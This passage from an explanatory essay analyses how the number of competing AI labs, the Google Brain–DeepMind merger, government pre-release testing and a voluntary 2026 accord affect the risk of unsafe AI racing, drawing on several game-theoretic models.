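Lower enmity also helps. With five teams that know nothing, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. They also think the most useful way to reduce the number of teams would be "to encourage groups to merge".

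They found that extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 6 and *e* is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In this case, only a team that knows it is weak takes risks, and such a team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

In the model, it is safer for companies to know less about their rivals, but false beliefs about rivals can be dangerous because one company thinking it is about to lose is enough to start a race. According to Mallaby's biography, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar.

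### When the merged teams still have rivals

Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind looks at first like the kind that Armstrong and colleagues recommended. If the racers in early 2023 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Brain and DeepMind, the merger cut their number from five to four. In the table's first column, the chance of disaster then falls from 60% to 50%.

That probably overstates the merger's benefit to safety, because Google already owned both Brain and DeepMind. If five evenly matched teams are racing and Brain cuts its safety precautions, a quarter of its extra chance of winning comes at DeepMind's expense, so Google gains nothing from that quarter. Google therefore already had less reason than an independent company to let Brain cut corners. The merger also left OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the race, with no more reason to like Google than before.

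The model also treats a merged team as no more capable than either of the teams that formed it, whereas Google merged its groups to get a more capable one. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that OpenAI has a capability of 1, Brain 0.5 and DeepMind 0.4. With *e* at 1, OpenAI leads by 0.5 and can afford a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. What happens after a merger depends on how strong the merged team is:

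Merged team reaches 0.9: the gap is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%

Merged team reaches 1.6: the gap is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%

So a merger that lets a company nearly catch up makes the race more dangerous, while one that puts it far ahead makes the race safer. Google was behind when it merged its groups and has since been in a close contest, which is the more dangerous case. These capabilities are invented, and a real leader may not know how near its rivals are. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people chose between safe and unsafe development, also suggests that close contests encourage risk-taking, at least by the person who is losing.

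As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model assumes that a disaster hurts every firm equally. That may be true of a catastrophe, but smaller failures mostly hurt the company responsible. If Gemini gave someone dangerous medical advice, Google would face the lawsuits and might lose customers to OpenAI. The model leaves out this selfish reason for companies to be careful, though the reason may not extend to the worst risks.

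*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model in which labs choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that develops more capable AI sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Each lab considers only its own share of the danger it creates. When there are more labs, that share is smaller and each lab has more rivals to take the prize from.

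| Racing labs | Compute spent on capability | Months to reach the most advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

These figures are high because Gan starts from another group's judgement that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. He also tries 25%, and he calls the numbers a scenario, not an estimate. The difference between the rows is the part relevant to mergers. Even if Brain and DeepMind counted as separate labs, going from five labs to four would not change the risk, and going from four to three would cut it by only 6 percentage points. Gan also assumes that each lab keeps its own compute when the number of labs changes, so he doesn't consider two labs pooling their chips.

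A rule that made all three labs slow down would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one lab slowed to the same pace, the risk would fall to 57%, because the others would keep racing, though less hard. A merged Google could therefore achieve only about a quarter of the reduction by itself, however careful it became.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the labs to slow down together, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon supported the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). But Hassabis had stopped running Google DeepMind the month before, so Pichai and Koray Kavukcuoglu would have to agree for Google to take part.

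Fudenberg and Koh study when two profit-seeking firms can slow down without a government making them. As Gan summarises their results, the firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to maintain when they can hide what their models can do. Secrecy is therefore harmful in this setting, although it helps in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The two results are compatible because rivals without an agreement may panic when they see a competitor catching up, while rivals with one need to check that nobody is cheating. Consolidation could make that checking easier, since inspectors would have fewer groups to look for inside each company.

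### One lab to inspect

Consolidation already makes it simpler for governments to test AI models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, as Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with the government since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Because one unit builds all of Google's most advanced models, the testers can deal with one set of people and one set of safety rules. In 2022 they would have had to examine models from two units, DeepMind's Gopher and Google Research's PaLM.

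Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House went through its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but didn't publish it. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test was easy.

Customers can put pressure on a single developer too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies AI to other firms, which lose money when it is unsafe and will therefore pay more for a safer model. Competition among those firms generally leads the supplier to invest more in safety. Google DeepMind supplies models to many competing businesses through Google Cloud, so it may face some of this pressure. But the argument applies only to harms that cost the customers money. A business that uses Gemini to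 answer emails wouldn't pay extra for safeguards that stop a stranger from using it to make a weapon.

Against all this, a merged company has only one chance to catch a mistake. Suppose that each new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that reviewers miss a fifth of such flaws. Then 2% of releases are dangerous. If two separate labs each release a model, the chance that at least one is dangerous is:

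1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

The merged lab releases one model, so its chance of releasing an undetected flaw is 2%. If it also combines the two review teams and they now miss only a tenth of flaws, the chance falls to 1%.

A flaw that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if only one model has it, so the merged lab is safer because it releases one model instead of two. For a flaw that lets hackers take over any product using the model, the number of products that fail together also matters. Suppose two labs each supplied half of Google's products, and each lab's model had an independent 2% chance of having the flaw. The chance that all the products would be vulnerable at once would be 0.02², or 0.04%. With one model, it would be 2%, or 50 times higher. Labs often make the same mistakes, so the real difference would be smaller.

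These calculations leave out the possibility that one group would object to the other's work. Brain's researchers had the expertise to find problems in DeepMind's models, and no career at DeepMind to protect. But both groups answered to Pichai, and a group that criticised its rival might have looked jealous. Nobody seems to have described a case of either group stopping the other's release on safety grounds, so the merger probably removed a potential check more than a working one.

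A company can merge its labs and still have someone to raise safety objections. On 29 September 2026, Google and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan describes. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure the controls work, use an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

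The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, when every lab raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%, because the labs respond by racing harder.

Still, the board committee is the closest thing Google has promised to the ethics board that DeepMind's founders wanted in 2014, and it could act before AGI arrives. But its job is to oversee the audit results, which is a weaker power than being able to stop a release.
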